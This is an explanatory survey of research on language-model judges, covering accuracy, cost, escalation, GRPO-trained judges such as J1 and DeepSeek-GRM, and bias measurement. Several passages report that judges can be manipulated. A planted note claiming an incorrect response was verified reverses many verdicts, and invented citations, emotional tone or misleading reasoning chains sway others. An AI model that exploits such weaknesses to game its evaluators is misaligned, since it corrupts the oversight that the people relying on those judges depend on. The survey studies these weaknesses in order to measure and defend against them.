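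Every result comes from a single run. Subramanian also did not test the thinking judges on the human votes from MT-Bench, so the comparison provides little evidence about whether reasoning can replace size when people simply prefer different answers.

A small thinking judge can also be slower than a larger model. On a shared laptop, Qwen3.5-4B took a median of 117 seconds per judgment and wrote 3,319 thinking tokens, while Kev-4B took 0.70 seconds. GPT-5.6 with reasoning took 2.7 seconds over the internet. These times depend heavily on the hardware.

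### Long inputs

Reasoning made less difference when the input was long. Subramanian used 243 pairs from LongRewardBench, in which a judge reads a context of about 4,000 to 64,000 tokens before comparing two responses. GPT-5.6 scored 81.3% without reasoning and 82.7% with it. Opus 5.5, which did better than GPT-5.6 on the three shorter tests, scored only 71.8% with thinking.

Kev-4B's accuracy fell from 78.0% at 4,000 tokens to 59.3% at 8,000, while GPT-5.6 without reasoning stayed above 80% at both lengths. Another small decision model, the 4.5B pplx-flash, did better than Kev-4B. It scored 70.1% on the 221 pairs it answered, close to the 70.8% that its 27B sibling, pplx-decider, scored on the full set. Training for long inputs may matter as much as size here too.

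### Reasoning once and judging many times

A judge that cannot reason can use an answer that another model worked out. In Subramanian's study, GPT-5.6 with reasoning solved each problem once and wrote a short reference answer. The decision model then only had to check whether a response's final answer agreed with it. Zheng and colleagues had used a similar method to help GPT-4 grade mathematics.

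With a reference answer, Kev-4B's accuracy on JudgeBench rose from 66.6% to 88.0%, slightly more than Qwen3.5-4B achieved with its own reasoning. Eleven of the 14 decision models scored between 90.3% and 93.4%, statistically indistinguishable from Opus 5.5 and from GPT-5.6 with reasoning. A large reasoning model still solves the problem to produce the reference answer, so these results don't show that size and reasoning are unnecessary. If the reference answer is wrong, every judgment based on it is likely to be wrong too.

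The method works only when a question has a single answer that the judge can check. On the part of RewardBench 2 that tests exact instructions, such as a required word count or format, Kev-4B scored 28% with a reference and 50% with a checklist, a set of yes/no questions about each response. Over the whole benchmark, 11 of the 14 models scored lower with a reference than with a checklist.

References save the most money when many responses share a prompt. In best-of-16 selection, a model writes 16 answers to a question and the judge picks one. Subramanian tested this on 180 questions from mathematics and science benchmarks and a broader academic test, all with checkable answers.

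| Judge | Picks a correct answer | Cost per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 75.7% | $0.0027 |
| Kev-4B with a reference | 87.2% | $0.0049 |
| Jev 1.14 with a reference | 90.8% | $0.0051 |
| GPT-5.6 with reasoning | 91.2% | $0.0827 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with thinking | 94.6% | $0.1308 |

For 16 responses to a question, Jev with a reference costs about one sixteenth as much as GPT-5.6 with reasoning, because GPT-5.6 reasons once for the question instead of once per response. Judging all 16 with GPT-5.6 reasoning costs $0.0827, or $0.0052 each. Most of the saving disappears when each reference is used for only one judgment. On JudgeBench, 1,000 judgments cost $4.47 with Kev-4B and a reference and $6.76 with GPT-5.6 reasoning directly. These are list prices, and Subramanian had to assume which GPT-5.6 pricing tier the service used.

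Without a reference, the best decision model did clearly worse than GPT-5.6 and Opus 5.5. On 300 questions that also included programming and instruction following, DReX-Max with a checklist picked a correct answer 79.3% of the time, compared with 87.7% for GPT-5.6 with reasoning and 90.7% for Opus 5.5.

The scoring scale can hide the value of a stronger judge. In an earlier run, Subramanian had the generative judges score each response from 1 to 6, and Opus 5.5 gave the top score to an average of 10.2 of the 16 responses. With ties split evenly, it picked a correct answer 67.3% of the time. A scale from 1 to 100 cut the average number of tied responses to 1.9 and raised its accuracy to 90.7%.

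Before using a cheap judge to select or train on many responses, a developer should also test whether the responses can manipulate it. Subramanian added a note to the incorrect response saying that someone had verified it. The note reversed at most 4.7% of correct verdicts for five of the 14 decision models, but 23.3% for Jev and 49.0% for Mercury-Decide, two of the others. The rate was 77.3% for Qwen3.5-4B without thinking and at most 2.3% for the four main generative judges.

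### Sending uncertain cases to a stronger judge

Developers can also save money by using an expensive judge only when a cheap one is unsure. Subramanian used 30% of each benchmark to set a confidence threshold, then tested it on the rest. The decision model judged every item, and any item it judged with confidence below the threshold went to Opus 5.5.

On LLMBar, pplx-decider escalated 17% of items and reached 91.7% accuracy, the same as Opus 5.5 alone, at 21% of the cost. But pplx-decider had already scored 90.0% without escalation. The test part of LLMBar has about 290 pairs, so escalation produced a net gain of only about five correct judgments.

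JudgeBench is a better test because the two judges differed more in accuracy. Alone, pplx-decider scored 81.5% and Opus 5.5 scored 94.4%. Escalating 41% of items to Opus 5.5 raised pplx-decider's score to 91.5%, at 43% of the cost of using Opus 5.5 throughout. Escalating the same number of items at random would have given 86.7%, so pplx-decider's confidence was a useful guide to its mistakes.

A weak first judge saves much less. Kev-4B had to escalate 80% of LLMBar items to reach 91.0%, partly because its confidence did not separate its right and wrong verdicts as well. The threshold can also fail on new data. On RewardBench 2, Jev escalated nothing at its chosen threshold, so its accuracy stayed at 82.0%, while Opus 5.5 scored 90.5%. Subramanian recommends setting the threshold with a few hundred labeled items from the task the judge will be used for.

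## Judges trained to reason, and the biases they keep

Asking a judge to explain itself doesn't change the model, so a judge that tends to praise both answers will still do so, at greater length. Training can change such tendencies. Developers have the model write several rationales for the same pair of responses, each ending in a verdict. They reward the rationales whose verdict matches a label, then adjust the model's parameters to make such rationales more likely. They don't have to specify what good reasoning looks like or supply examples of it.

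### How J1 learns from its own verdicts

In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe one of these methods in detail. They trained two of Meta's Llama models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, on 22,000 pairs of responses with no human labels.

About 17,000 of the questions come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. To produce the worse response, a model writes a distorted version of the question and answers that instead. The other 5,000 questions are competition problems from the MATH dataset, where the worse response reaches a wrong answer. The researchers therefore know which response should win even when a question has no single right answer. A judge trained on these labels learns to notice when a response has missed the question or made a mistake, but the labels contain little information about which of two sound answers people would prefer.

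The judge reads a question, x, and two responses, a and b, then writes a rationale and a verdict. The basic reward is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. To reduce position bias, the researchers also show each pair in the opposite order and use a stricter reward:

r = 1 if the verdict is correct for both (x, a, b) and (x, b, a), and 0 otherwise

A judge that always picks the first response is right in exactly one of the two orders. It averages 0.5 under the basic reward, the same as guessing, but never earns the stricter reward.

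The training algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each prompt, the judge writes a group of G outputs, o₁ to o_G, which earn rewards r₁ to r_G. GRPO then compares each reward with the rest of the group to get an advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Suppose six of eight outputs reach the correct verdict. The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct output has an advantage of about 0.58 and each wrong one has −1.73. If two of the eight are correct, each of those two has an advantage of 1.73, so a rare success has more influence than a common one. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, the advantages are zero and the judge learns nothing from that prompt.

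In its standard form, GRPO adjusts the judge to maximize

E[ (1/G) Σᵢ (1/|oᵢ|) Σₜ min(ρᵢₜ Aᵢ, clip(ρᵢₜ, 1−ε, 1+ε) Aᵢ) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here |oᵢ| is the number of tokens in output i, and ρᵢₜ is the probability the updated judge gives to token t of that output, divided by the token's probability when the output was generated. Making the tokens of a good output more likely raises the objective. The clip function removes the incentive to change any token's probability by more than a fraction ε in one update. The last term, weighted by β, penalizes the judge, π, for drifting too far from the original model, π₀.

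Every token in an output has the same advantage, so training reinforces a rationale that contains a false statement as much as a sound one if both end in the correct verdict.

Whitehouse and colleagues report that the trained judges outline criteria, write their own reference answers, recheck each response and compare the two responses. Other researchers had written much the same steps into prompts by hand. The team also trained a pointwise version, which scores each response alone from 0 to 10. It receives a reward of 1 if it gives the better response the higher score, so it can learn from pairwise labels without ever seeing both responses together.

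### What the training improved

The table compares J1 with the models it started from and with three other judges that reason. PPE (Preference Proxy Evaluations) has about 10,200 pairs with human preference labels and 12,700 with correctness labels. The human preferences come from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two chatbots' answers. On JudgeBench, a judge sees the two answers in both orders and has to be right each time, so random guessing would score 25%.

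| Judge | PPE, human preference | PPE, correctness | RewardBench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.4% | 54.7% | 69.5% | 32.3% |
| J1 8B | 60.3% | 59.2% | 85.7% | 42.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.9% | 65.7% | 85.4% | 48.6% |
| R1-distilled Llama 70B | 66.1% | 71.1% | 86.9% | 46.0% |
| EvalPlanner 70B | 65.6% | 70.2% | 93.8% | 56.6% |
| J1 70B | 66.3% | 72.9% | 93.3% | 60.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (671B) | 68.0% | 76.5% | 90.6% | 68.9% |

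Training raised the 70B judge's accuracy on the correctness labels by 7.2 points, more than 12 unpaired standard errors, but raised its accuracy on the human preferences by only 0.4 points, less than one standard error. The 8B judge gained 4.5 points on the correctness labels and 3.9 on the human preferences, but even after training it was much less accurate than the untrained 70B model.

EvalPlanner learned from the same pairs through direct preference optimization, which teaches a model to prefer good rationales to bad ones using samples collected in advance. GRPO instead keeps sampling new rationales as the judge changes. J1 scored 2.7 points higher than EvalPlanner on PPE's correctness labels and slightly lower on RewardBench. The RewardBench scores probably overstate J1's ability a little, since Whitehouse and colleagues used that benchmark to choose which version of the model to keep.

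The R1-distilled model shows that general reasoning training doesn't always make a judge consistent. It learned from 800,000 examples of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and was 5.4 points more accurate than Llama 3.3 70B on PPE's correctness labels. But it scored 14 points lower than J1 on JudgeBench, where a judge loses credit if its verdict depends on the order of the responses.

### DeepSeek-GRM and voting

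Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, trained a judge to write its own criteria. The judge, DeepSeek-GRM, has 27 billion parameters and is based on Google's Gemma 2. For each question, it writes a set of principles, uses them to critique the responses, and gives each response a whole-number score from 1 to 10. It can score any number of responses in one prompt.

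An early experiment showed that the choice of principles matters. On the Chat Hard part of RewardBench, which contains misleading pairs, Gemma's accuracy was 59.1% without principles, 64.0% with principles it wrote itself, and 68.0% with filtered principles from GPT-4o. The researchers kept only the principles that led GPT-4o to the right scores. Because this filter used the labels of the test questions, the 68.0% overstates what a judge could achieve unaided.

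The training has two stages. In the first, models judge labeled examples several times, and the researchers keep the outputs that favor the right response. They discard questions that the models always get right, as too easy. When the models keep failing, the researchers can reveal the best response and ask for a critique, though critiques written this way sometimes skipped the reasoning. The second stage uses GRPO with a simple reward:

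r = +1 if the best response gets the highest score outright, and −1 otherwise

A tie earns −1, which encourages the judge to score the responses differently. If there is only one response, its score must match the label exactly. The labels come from existing preference datasets and other labeled responses. According to Whitehouse and colleagues, DeepSeek-GRM used 1.27 million examples in the first stage and 237,000 in the second, compared with J1's 22,000 pairs.

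To judge a new set of responses, DeepSeek-GRM can write k separate judgments and add up the scores. If Sᵢⱼ is the score of response i in judgment j, the final score is

Sᵢ* = Σⱼ Sᵢⱼ

Suppose three judgments give response A scores of 7, 8 and 7, and response B scores of 7, 7 and 6. The first judgment is a tie, but A wins overall by 22 to 20. With 32 judgments, the total can range from 32 to 320, so ties become rare. Each judgment uses new principles, and the researchers shuffle the responses each time to reduce position bias. Feng and colleagues found that changing criteria made judges inconsistent from one pair to the next, but here the variety may help, because the total reflects many points of view.

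Some sampled critiques will be poor, so Liu and colleagues trained a second model, called a meta reward model, to predict whether a critique is correct. They count only the judgments it rates highest. With 32 samples and this filter, accuracy on PPE rose from 64.7% to 67.2% on human preferences and from 59.8% to 63.2% on correctness. A plain vote of 32 samples improved J1 70B by less than a point on each.

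Voting also helped these judges more than it helped PaLM 2, whose agreement with people fell when Lee and colleagues averaged over sampled rationales. This may be because GRPO trains a judge on randomly sampled rationales, so sampling at judging time no longer produces unusually bad ones.

A judge that writes critiques isn't always better than one that doesn't. DeepSeek-BTRM, an ordinary reward model of the same size that returns only a number, scored 68.3% on PPE's human preferences and 66.7% on correctness. DeepSeek-GRM scored lower on both, even with voting. But on RMB, DeepSeek-BTRM scored 57.9%, while an ordinary LLM judge scored 64.8%.

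### The same models with thinking on and off

*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* compares three small Qwen3 models that let the user turn thinking on or off. The researchers tested them on RewardBench, presenting every pair in both orders. The table gives the average accuracy over the benchmark's four parts and how much computation thinking required.

| Model | Accuracy: thinking off → on | Computation compared with thinking off |
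|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 51.9% → 62.0% | 2.2 times |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 67.6% → 77.9% | 1.8 times |
| Qwen3-4B | 79.1% → 89.7% | 1.8 times |

Thinking added about 10 points at every size, which brought the 1.7B model close to the 4B model's score without thinking. Even with thinking, the smallest model scored below 50% on Chat Hard and on the safety questions, which is worse than guessing.

The researchers also tried to help the 4B model without turning on thinking. Seven solved examples raised its accuracy by 4.5 points but took 8.2 times the computation, because they made the prompt much longer. A rubric added 4.9 points at 1.3 times the computation. A reference answer from Claude 3.5 Sonnet added 6.2 points at 1.4 times the computation, apparently not counting what Claude used to produce the answer.

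On safety questions, the judge scored 95.3% with the rubric and 87.7% with thinking. The rubric defined a proper refusal and penalized needless refusals, which gave the judge rules it could not have worked out by reasoning. The 1.7B model showed the same pattern, but the 0.6B model scored lower with the rubric than without it.

The computation figures may understate how much thinking slows a judge down in practice. They measure arithmetic operations, but a model can read a long prompt in parallel, while it has to write its reasoning one token at a time. Thinking that doubles the arithmetic can therefore increase the waiting time by a much larger factor.

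Most of the improvement came from hard questions. On RewardBench's reasoning part, which covers mathematics and code, the 4B model got 16.6% of cases right only with thinking and 1.7% right only when answering directly. In ordinary chat, the figures were 2.7% and 1.8%, a difference that could easily be due to chance because that part has only 358 pairs.

The 4B model's gain on M-RewardBench follows the same pattern. Its average score over 23 languages, on a 20% sample of the benchmark, rose from 75.57 to 84.45. Every language improved, by between 4.8 points (simplified Chinese) and 13.1 points (Persian). The reasoning score rose from 73.3 to 93.6, while the chat score stayed at about 94.

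Newer evidence supports the gain in accuracy. Thinking also helped Qwen3.5-4B in Subramanian's 2026 test, where most labels again marked correctness or instruction following.

The 2025 study also concludes that thinking makes judges less biased. The researchers took 1,000 examples from RewardBench, changed something that should not affect the verdict, and recorded how often the 4B model kept its choice.

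| Change | Verdict unchanged: thinking off → on |
|---|---|
| Swap the two responses | 83.4% → 91.3% |
| Claim that 90% of people prefer one response | 86.6% → 91.8% |
| Name a supposed author, such as ChatGPT or a human expert | 91.2% → 93.2% |
| Give an assistant a demographic identity | 87.8% → 93.2% |
| Add an irrelevant sentence about an assistant | 89.2% → 93.8% |
| Make the worse response longer | 73.9% → 83.5% |

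Thinking helped on average with every change, although on Chat Hard the model became slightly more sensitive to the supposed author. But without thinking, the irrelevant sentence, such as one about volunteering at an animal shelter, altered 10.8% of verdicts, more than the supposed author did. The model chose its tokens partly at random in both modes, so some verdicts would have changed even with the same prompt. Thinking may have made the model less biased, its verdicts more repeatable, or both.

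### Separating bias from inconsistency

The robustness rate is the share of verdicts that stay the same when a researcher changes the prompt to test for a bias. *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used it in CALM, a set of tests for 12 biases. Interpreting it also requires the consistency rate, the share of verdicts that stay the same when the judge gets the original prompt twice.

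Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, measure both. Let yᵢ be the verdict on an original prompt, y′ᵢ the verdict when they send it again, and ŷᵢ the verdict on the altered version. Over a test with N altered prompts,

RR = (1/N) Σᵢ 1{ŷᵢ = yᵢ}

CR = (1/N) Σᵢ 1{y′ᵢ = yᵢ}

E = (1 − RR) − (1 − CR) = CR − RR

The excess, E, is the share of verdicts that change with the alteration minus the share that change without it. Suppose one judge has a robustness rate of 87% and a consistency rate of 90%, while another has rates of 92% and 100%. The first judge's excess is 3 points and the second's is 8, even though the second has the higher robustness rate.

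This correction can reverse a conclusion. Lukassen and colleagues compared typical decision models with typical language-model judges from 2026. The decision models were less biased in eight of eleven tests when measured by the robustness rate, but in only three when measured by the excess, because they almost never change a verdict by chance.

The excess can slightly understate an inconsistent judge's bias, because a random change sometimes cancels one that the alteration caused. An excess can also arise by chance. To test for this, the researchers repeatedly shuffled which of the judge's answers to an item counted as the repeat and which as the answer to the altered version, then counted how often an equally large excess appeared. They call an excess a bias only when the lower end of its 95% interval is above 5 points.

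*Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) applies the same idea to rankings. Its researchers reverse the scoring scale, so that a low number becomes the best score, and compare how systems rank under the reversed and usual scales. They measure agreement between rankings with Kendall's tau. The effect of the reversal is the agreement between two identical runs with the usual scale minus the agreement between the usual and reversed rankings.

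### Judges of 2024 and 2026

Lukassen and colleagues tested two language-model judges from 2024, five from 2026, and eight decision models. They used CALM's tests for nine biases and added three tests of their own. The judges compared 13,251 altered prompts and saw each of 972 original prompts twice.

The prompts come from two sets. CALM uses the first to test changes in the writing. It has mathematics and science questions, each with two correct answers, one of which GPT-4 Turbo wrote to be clearer. The second has real user questions, each with a preferred and a rejected response, taken from datasets for training chatbots. The accuracy figures therefore measure agreement with these datasets' labels, not with new raters. In the table, the figures after the arrows show average accuracy after the researchers altered the prompts.

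| Judge | Average excess | Same verdict on repeat, user questions | Accuracy on user questions | Accuracy on mathematics and science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 14.0 | 95.9% | 56% → 53% | 86% → 81% |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 8.7 | 95.4% | 65% → 64% | 99% → 87% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 11.3 | 98.2% | 76% → 72% | 94% → 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 9.3 | 96.4% | 80% → 74% | 97% → 84% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.7 | 97.0% | 80% → 74% | 96% → 84% |
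| Qwen3.8-27B | 8.6 | 91.1% | 72% → 69% | 97% → 83% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 9.7 | 90.7% | 72% → 67% | 98% → 81% |

The newer judges are clearly more accurate on the user questions, but their average excess is no lower than GPT-4o's. They improved most on position bias. Swapping the responses produced an excess of 37 and 21 points for the two older judges and at most 6 for the newer ones. None of the five newer judges measurably favored an answer because most people supposedly prefer it or a famous model supposedly wrote it.

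Emotional tone and invented citations affected the newer judges as much as the older ones. Tone also had the largest effect on decision models. Rewriting the better answer to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful reduced a typical decision model's accuracy from 99% to 42%.

The newer judges also penalize padding, which GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded. When the researchers padded the better response, all five newer judges switched away from it often enough to count as biased. CALM's original test pads only the worse response, so a judge that dislikes padding looks robust on that test. Invented citations have a similar effect. The typical decision model's accuracy rose from 66% to 81% when the worse response had one and fell to 41% when the better response did. A fair test therefore has to try each change on each response separately.

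Some of these reactions may be sensible. Padding can make a good answer worse, some of the invented citations are implausible, and an angry rewrite may also be less clear. The researchers didn't ask people to judge the altered answers, so the study can't distinguish bias from a reasonable change in judgment.

Adding more judges would not help much, because the same prompts mislead nearly all of them. In a statistical model of the changed verdicts, the correlation between decision models and the 2026 judges was 0.95 across prompts. This fits Goel and colleagues' finding that capable models share mistakes.

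The study doesn't show whether reasoning made the 2026 judges less sensitive to position. All seven language-model judges wrote a short explanation, and two of the newer ones also reasoned in hidden text at a low setting, but the models differ in training and size too. A comparison within one model family is more suggestive: claims about what most people prefer changed 6% of Qwen3.8-27B's verdicts beyond chance, compared with 26% and 27% for two decision models built on it. Those two models didn't write an explanation, which might account for the difference, but so might their additional training or the format of the request.

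*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* also found severe biases in most of the judges it tested, including a strong general model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It tests for 12 biases and reports each judge's ordinary accuracy beside its sensitivity to those biases, so that a good result on one doesn't hide a poor result on the other.

### When a judge reads the answer's reasoning

Thinking models often show the reasoning behind their answers, which a judge can read whether or not it reasons itself. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, tested judges that wrote no reasoning of their own. Each judge saw a question and one answer, either alone or with the answering model's reasoning, and replied "certain" if it was sure the answer was correct and "uncertain" if not.

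The table shows results for 500 short factual questions from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. In the first two columns, the answers and reasoning come from Qwen3-8B, which answered 23.2% correctly. In the last two, they come from the much stronger DeepSeek-V3.1, which answered 46.4% correctly. Each cell gives the figure without the reasoning, then with it.

| Judge | Qwen3-8B's answers: accepted | Verdict matches the truth | DeepSeek-V3.1's answers: accepted | Verdict matches the truth |
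|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 57.8% → 88.0% | 58.2% → 33.2% | 46.6% → 94.2% | 75.8% → 50.6% |
| GPT-4o | 44.0% → 41.2% | 74.0% → 74.0% | 52.8% → 91.6% | 88.0% → 51.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 55.8% → 35.4% | 63.4% → 76.2% | 46.0% → 95.8% | 80.4% → 49.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43.0% → 18.8% | 75.8% → 84.0% | 48.8% → 69.8% | 90.0% → 55.8% |

Reading Qwen3-8B's reasoning misled the weak judge but helped two of the three strong ones. For example, when asked about the woman in the music video for Green Day's "21 Guns", Qwen3-8B placed the song on the wrong album, then developed a plausible story that ended with the wrong name. A strong judge can notice the album error, while a weak one is more likely to believe the story. DeepSeek-V3.1's reasoning misled every judge in the table, including DeepSeek-V3.1 itself.

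Showing a judge the reasoning can look like an improvement on easy mathematics. Qwen3-8B answered 94% of a set of grade-school problems correctly, so a judge that accepted every answer would be right 94% of the time. With the reasoning visible, the Qwen3-8B judge accepted 99% of answers, and its accuracy rose from 75.2% to 94.6%. On harder problems, with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the reasoning lowered its score from 67.9% to 57.9% and GPT-4o's from 95.7% to 90.0%. However, there were only 140 of these harder problems, and Llama 3.1 8B's score on them improved.

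Tu and colleagues then added irrelevant facts to Qwen3-8B's reasoning, such as how long the Earth takes to orbit the Sun. GPT-4o had accepted 48.6% of the answers without these facts. It accepted 18.4% when they came at the start of the reasoning, but the rate fell only to 39.2% when they came at the end. The researchers conclude that fluent reasoning makes an answer more convincing. But the added facts were true as well as irrelevant, so judges that reject an answer because of them are still reacting to presentation.

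The wording of the prompt may exaggerate some of these effects. A judge with only moderate confidence that an answer is right should reply "uncertain", which counts as a rejection. Some of the extra acceptances may therefore reflect higher confidence in answers that the judge already leaned toward accepting. Even so, accepting over 90% of answers when fewer than half are right is a serious failure. A developer who uses a judge without reasoning should generally show it only the final answer, unless tests on the task show that the judge can use the rest of the response.

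### Do judges prefer their own writing?

A judge might also favor answers that it wrote itself. Tu and colleagues found little sign of this. Qwen3-8B accepted 61.4% of its own answers when it assessed them immediately after writing them. When it acted as a separate judge and could see the reasoning, it accepted 61.7%, and the larger Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B accepted 62.6% and 65.1%. All of these judges belong to one family, however, so the test would miss a preference for Qwen models in general. Goel and colleagues found that judges are more generous to models whose mistakes resemble their own.

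Judges can also react to a label that says who wrote a text. *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) reports a small experiment with three current models, each called 3,648 times, in which the filename attributed a document to either a person or a language model. The language-model label tended to lower the score, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 on average preferred documents with that label. People had written all the documents, so the experiment doesn't show how the judges treat text that a model wrote.

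In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), the automated judge chose stories by reasoning models over stories by other models 98.3% of the time, while people chose them 55.2% of the time. One explanation for self-preference, that a judge likes text it finds predictable, doesn't seem to account for the judge's strong preference, because the reasoning models' stories were less predictable to Llama 3.1 70B, one of the models used for judging. The judge may have been rewarding some feature of the stories that matters much less to people.

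### Starting from disagreements with people

*Auditing the Judge*, by researchers at Microsoft and Yonsei University, starts from cases in which a judge and people disagree, whereas most bias tests start from a list of suspected weaknesses. The researchers look for features that could explain the disagreements, then add them one at a time to cases of agreement and record how often the judge changes its verdict. This makes the features they find more likely to be ones that the judge and people really treat differently.

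According to EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites*, the researchers used 1,830 cases from five public preference datasets in which the human raters unanimously disagreed with the judge. Rewriting an answer as a comprehensive list reversed 28.6% of verdicts on average across the judges. A focus on implementation reversed 19.6%, a professional tone 15.4%, technical jargon 8.3% and a narrative structure 7.9%. For GPT-4o, lists reversed 39.4% of verdicts and changes in length reversed 36.6%.

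These reversal rates are comparable with Lukassen and colleagues' excesses only after subtracting how often each judge's verdict changes when the same prompt is repeated. GPT-4o's changed about 5% of the time on the user questions in the October 2026 study. If the rate is similar here, most of the effect of lists and length remains after the subtraction.

The researchers also estimate each feature's effect by regression and subtract it from the judge's preference, which requires no further training. EconoTimes reports that this corrected about 31.8% of the preference shifts the biases had caused. A developer who knows a judge's biases therefore still cannot fully remove them by adjusting its scores afterward.

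## Why gains on checkable answers may not carry over to taste

When Whitehouse and colleagues trained a 70B judge to reason, its accuracy rose by 7.2 points on correctness labels but by only 0.4 points on human preferences. Reasoning may help mainly when a judge can work out which answer is better, and much less when the label records what a rater liked.

A judge can multiply to check whether 17 × 24 is 408 or 398, but no calculation can decide between two short stories. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) describes a popular Reddit story in which a tyrant queen wins over her opponents with absurd politeness, and a less popular one that crams in a soldier with a chip, a woman named Gabby and a shape-shifting monster. A judge could praise the humor of the first and the imagination of the second without knowing which one readers preferred.

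A simple model shows what the judge is missing. Let d₁ be story A's lead over story B in originality and d₂ its lead in style, and let w₁ and w₂ be the weights that raters give to these qualities. The raters prefer A if

w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ > 0

Suppose A leads B by 2 points on originality (d₁ = 2) and trails by 1 on style (d₂ = −1). Raters who weight the two equally prefer A (0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5), but raters who give style 80% of the weight prefer B (0.2 × 2 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.4). Writing a careful rationale can improve the judge's estimates of d₁ and d₂, but it gives the judge no new information about the raters' weights, w₁ and w₂. For a multiplication problem, nearly everyone puts all the weight on the right answer, so working out the answer is enough.

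Research on how models solve problems fits this view. In *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024), Sprague and colleagues reviewed more than 100 papers, ran their own tests, and found that chain-of-thought prompting helped mainly with mathematics and logic, and much less with other tasks. This is only background, because solving a problem is different from predicting which of two responses a person will choose.

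Noisy labels could also make gains on human preferences look small. If each label matches the majority view with probability q, and a judge's agreement with the majority view rises by Δ, its measured agreement rises by (2q − 1)Δ. When raters agree with each other 75% of the time, 2q − 1 is about 0.71, so a 7.2-point gain would shrink to 5.1 points. At 60% agreement, it would shrink to 3.2. Noise alone doesn't explain a gain of 0.4 points if training improved the judge equally on both kinds of pairs. But the 8B judge in the same study gained 3.9 points on human preferences and 4.5 on correctness, so a weaker judge may still have a lot to gain on both.

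### Verdicts that a judge can read off the text

*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) compared an earlier version of the decision model Jev with 16 other judges, mainly GPT-6 Astra at a low reasoning setting. Jev and GPT-6 Astra both scored 92.5% on 1,500 RewardBench pairs, but on JudgeBench Jev scored 78.6% and GPT-6 Astra 93.1%. The table groups items from several benchmarks by the skill they test.

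| Skill | GPT-6's lead over Jev |
|---|---|
| Chat quality | −2.2 points |
| Refusing harmful requests | −2.0 |
| Checking an answer against supplied evidence | 1.1 |
| Answering requests that deserve an answer | 1.6 |
| Expert knowledge | 7.0 |
| Following instructions | 7.6 |
| Code | 12.9 |
| Mathematics | 14.3 |
| Logic puzzles | 27.6 |

Li and colleagues conclude that Jev keeps up with the other judge when the verdict is evident from the text but falls behind when it has to work the verdict out. The gap depends less on the subject than on what the judge has to do. On RewardBench's code-repair pairs, where the bug is visible, both judges scored 99–100%. On LiveCodeBench problems, where a judge has to trace what a program does, Jev scored 21.4 points lower.

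Skywork-Reward-V2, an 8-billion-parameter reward model that also writes no reasoning, shows the same split, scoring 94.0% on RewardBench and 71.1% on JudgeBench. These models differ from GPT-6 in size and training as well as reasoning, so the gaps don't measure the effect of reasoning alone.

These results are also only indirect evidence about taste, because much of RewardBench tests correctness or safety. GPT-6 may also have a small advantage that the benchmark's labels don't show. One member of the team reviewed disputed items in a sample of 400 RewardBench pairs without seeing the labels or the judges' verdicts. Where Jev and GPT-6 disagreed, the reviewer sided with GPT-6 on 17 pairs and with Jev on 5, and could not decide on 7. By the reviewer's choices, GPT-6 was 3.0 points ahead on the sample.

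A judge that reasons can also fail on questions that don't involve taste. Li and colleagues asked three judges whether each of 200 general responses contained a hallucination (an invented claim), without giving them a source to check against. Jev matched the human labels 53.5% of the time and GPT-5.4, a reasoning model, 56.0%, both close to chance. Their average confidence was above 0.9. Most such questions have a factual answer, but the judges may have lacked the information to find it.

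### The same judge on right answers and human ratings

Subramanian's comparison is more direct because it tests GPT-5.6 against both correct answers and human ratings, with and without reasoning. For the human ratings, the judges scored 300 responses from HelpSteer2, whose annotators had rated helpfulness and correctness separately. The table shows the judges' rank correlations with those ratings beside their accuracy on JudgeBench.

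| Judge | Helpfulness ratings | Correctness ratings | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5, no thinking | 0.442 | 0.447 | 70.1% |
| GPT-5.6, no reasoning | 0.431 | 0.419 | 84.4% |
| GPT-5.6, with reasoning | 0.432 | 0.431 | 93.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, with thinking | 0.434 | 0.431 | 94.7% |

Reasoning raised GPT-5.6's accuracy on JudgeBench by 8.7 points but barely changed its correlation with human helpfulness ratings. Haiku scored nearly 25 points below Opus on JudgeBench, yet it matched the human ratings about as well as Opus did. With only 300 responses, each correlation has a 95% interval of roughly ±0.1, so a modest gain could have gone undetected.

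Taste is probably only part of the explanation. Reasoning also did little to improve GPT-5.6's correlation with the *correctness* ratings, which we would expect to rise if the judge found more errors that the annotators had also noticed. Perhaps few responses contained subtle errors, or the annotators missed them.

The judges could give only whole scores from 1 to 6, which may also have hidden some improvement. But on the same scale, reasoning raised GPT-5.6's rate of picking a correct answer in Subramanian's best-of-16 test from 50.0% to 57.9%.

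Six of the 14 decision models had correlations of 0.445 to 0.498 with helpfulness ratings, higher than any generative judge. The best, pplx-decider, had an interval of 0.39 to 0.59, which overlaps Haiku's interval of 0.34 to 0.53, so the decision models' lead could be due to chance. It could also come from their use of probabilities, which produce fewer ties than whole-number scores.

The instructions may have mattered too. Subramanian told every judge to put correctness first, then instruction following, then helpfulness, and not to reward length, formatting or a confident tone for their own sake. A judge that follows these priorities more carefully may not agree more often with annotators who had different ones.

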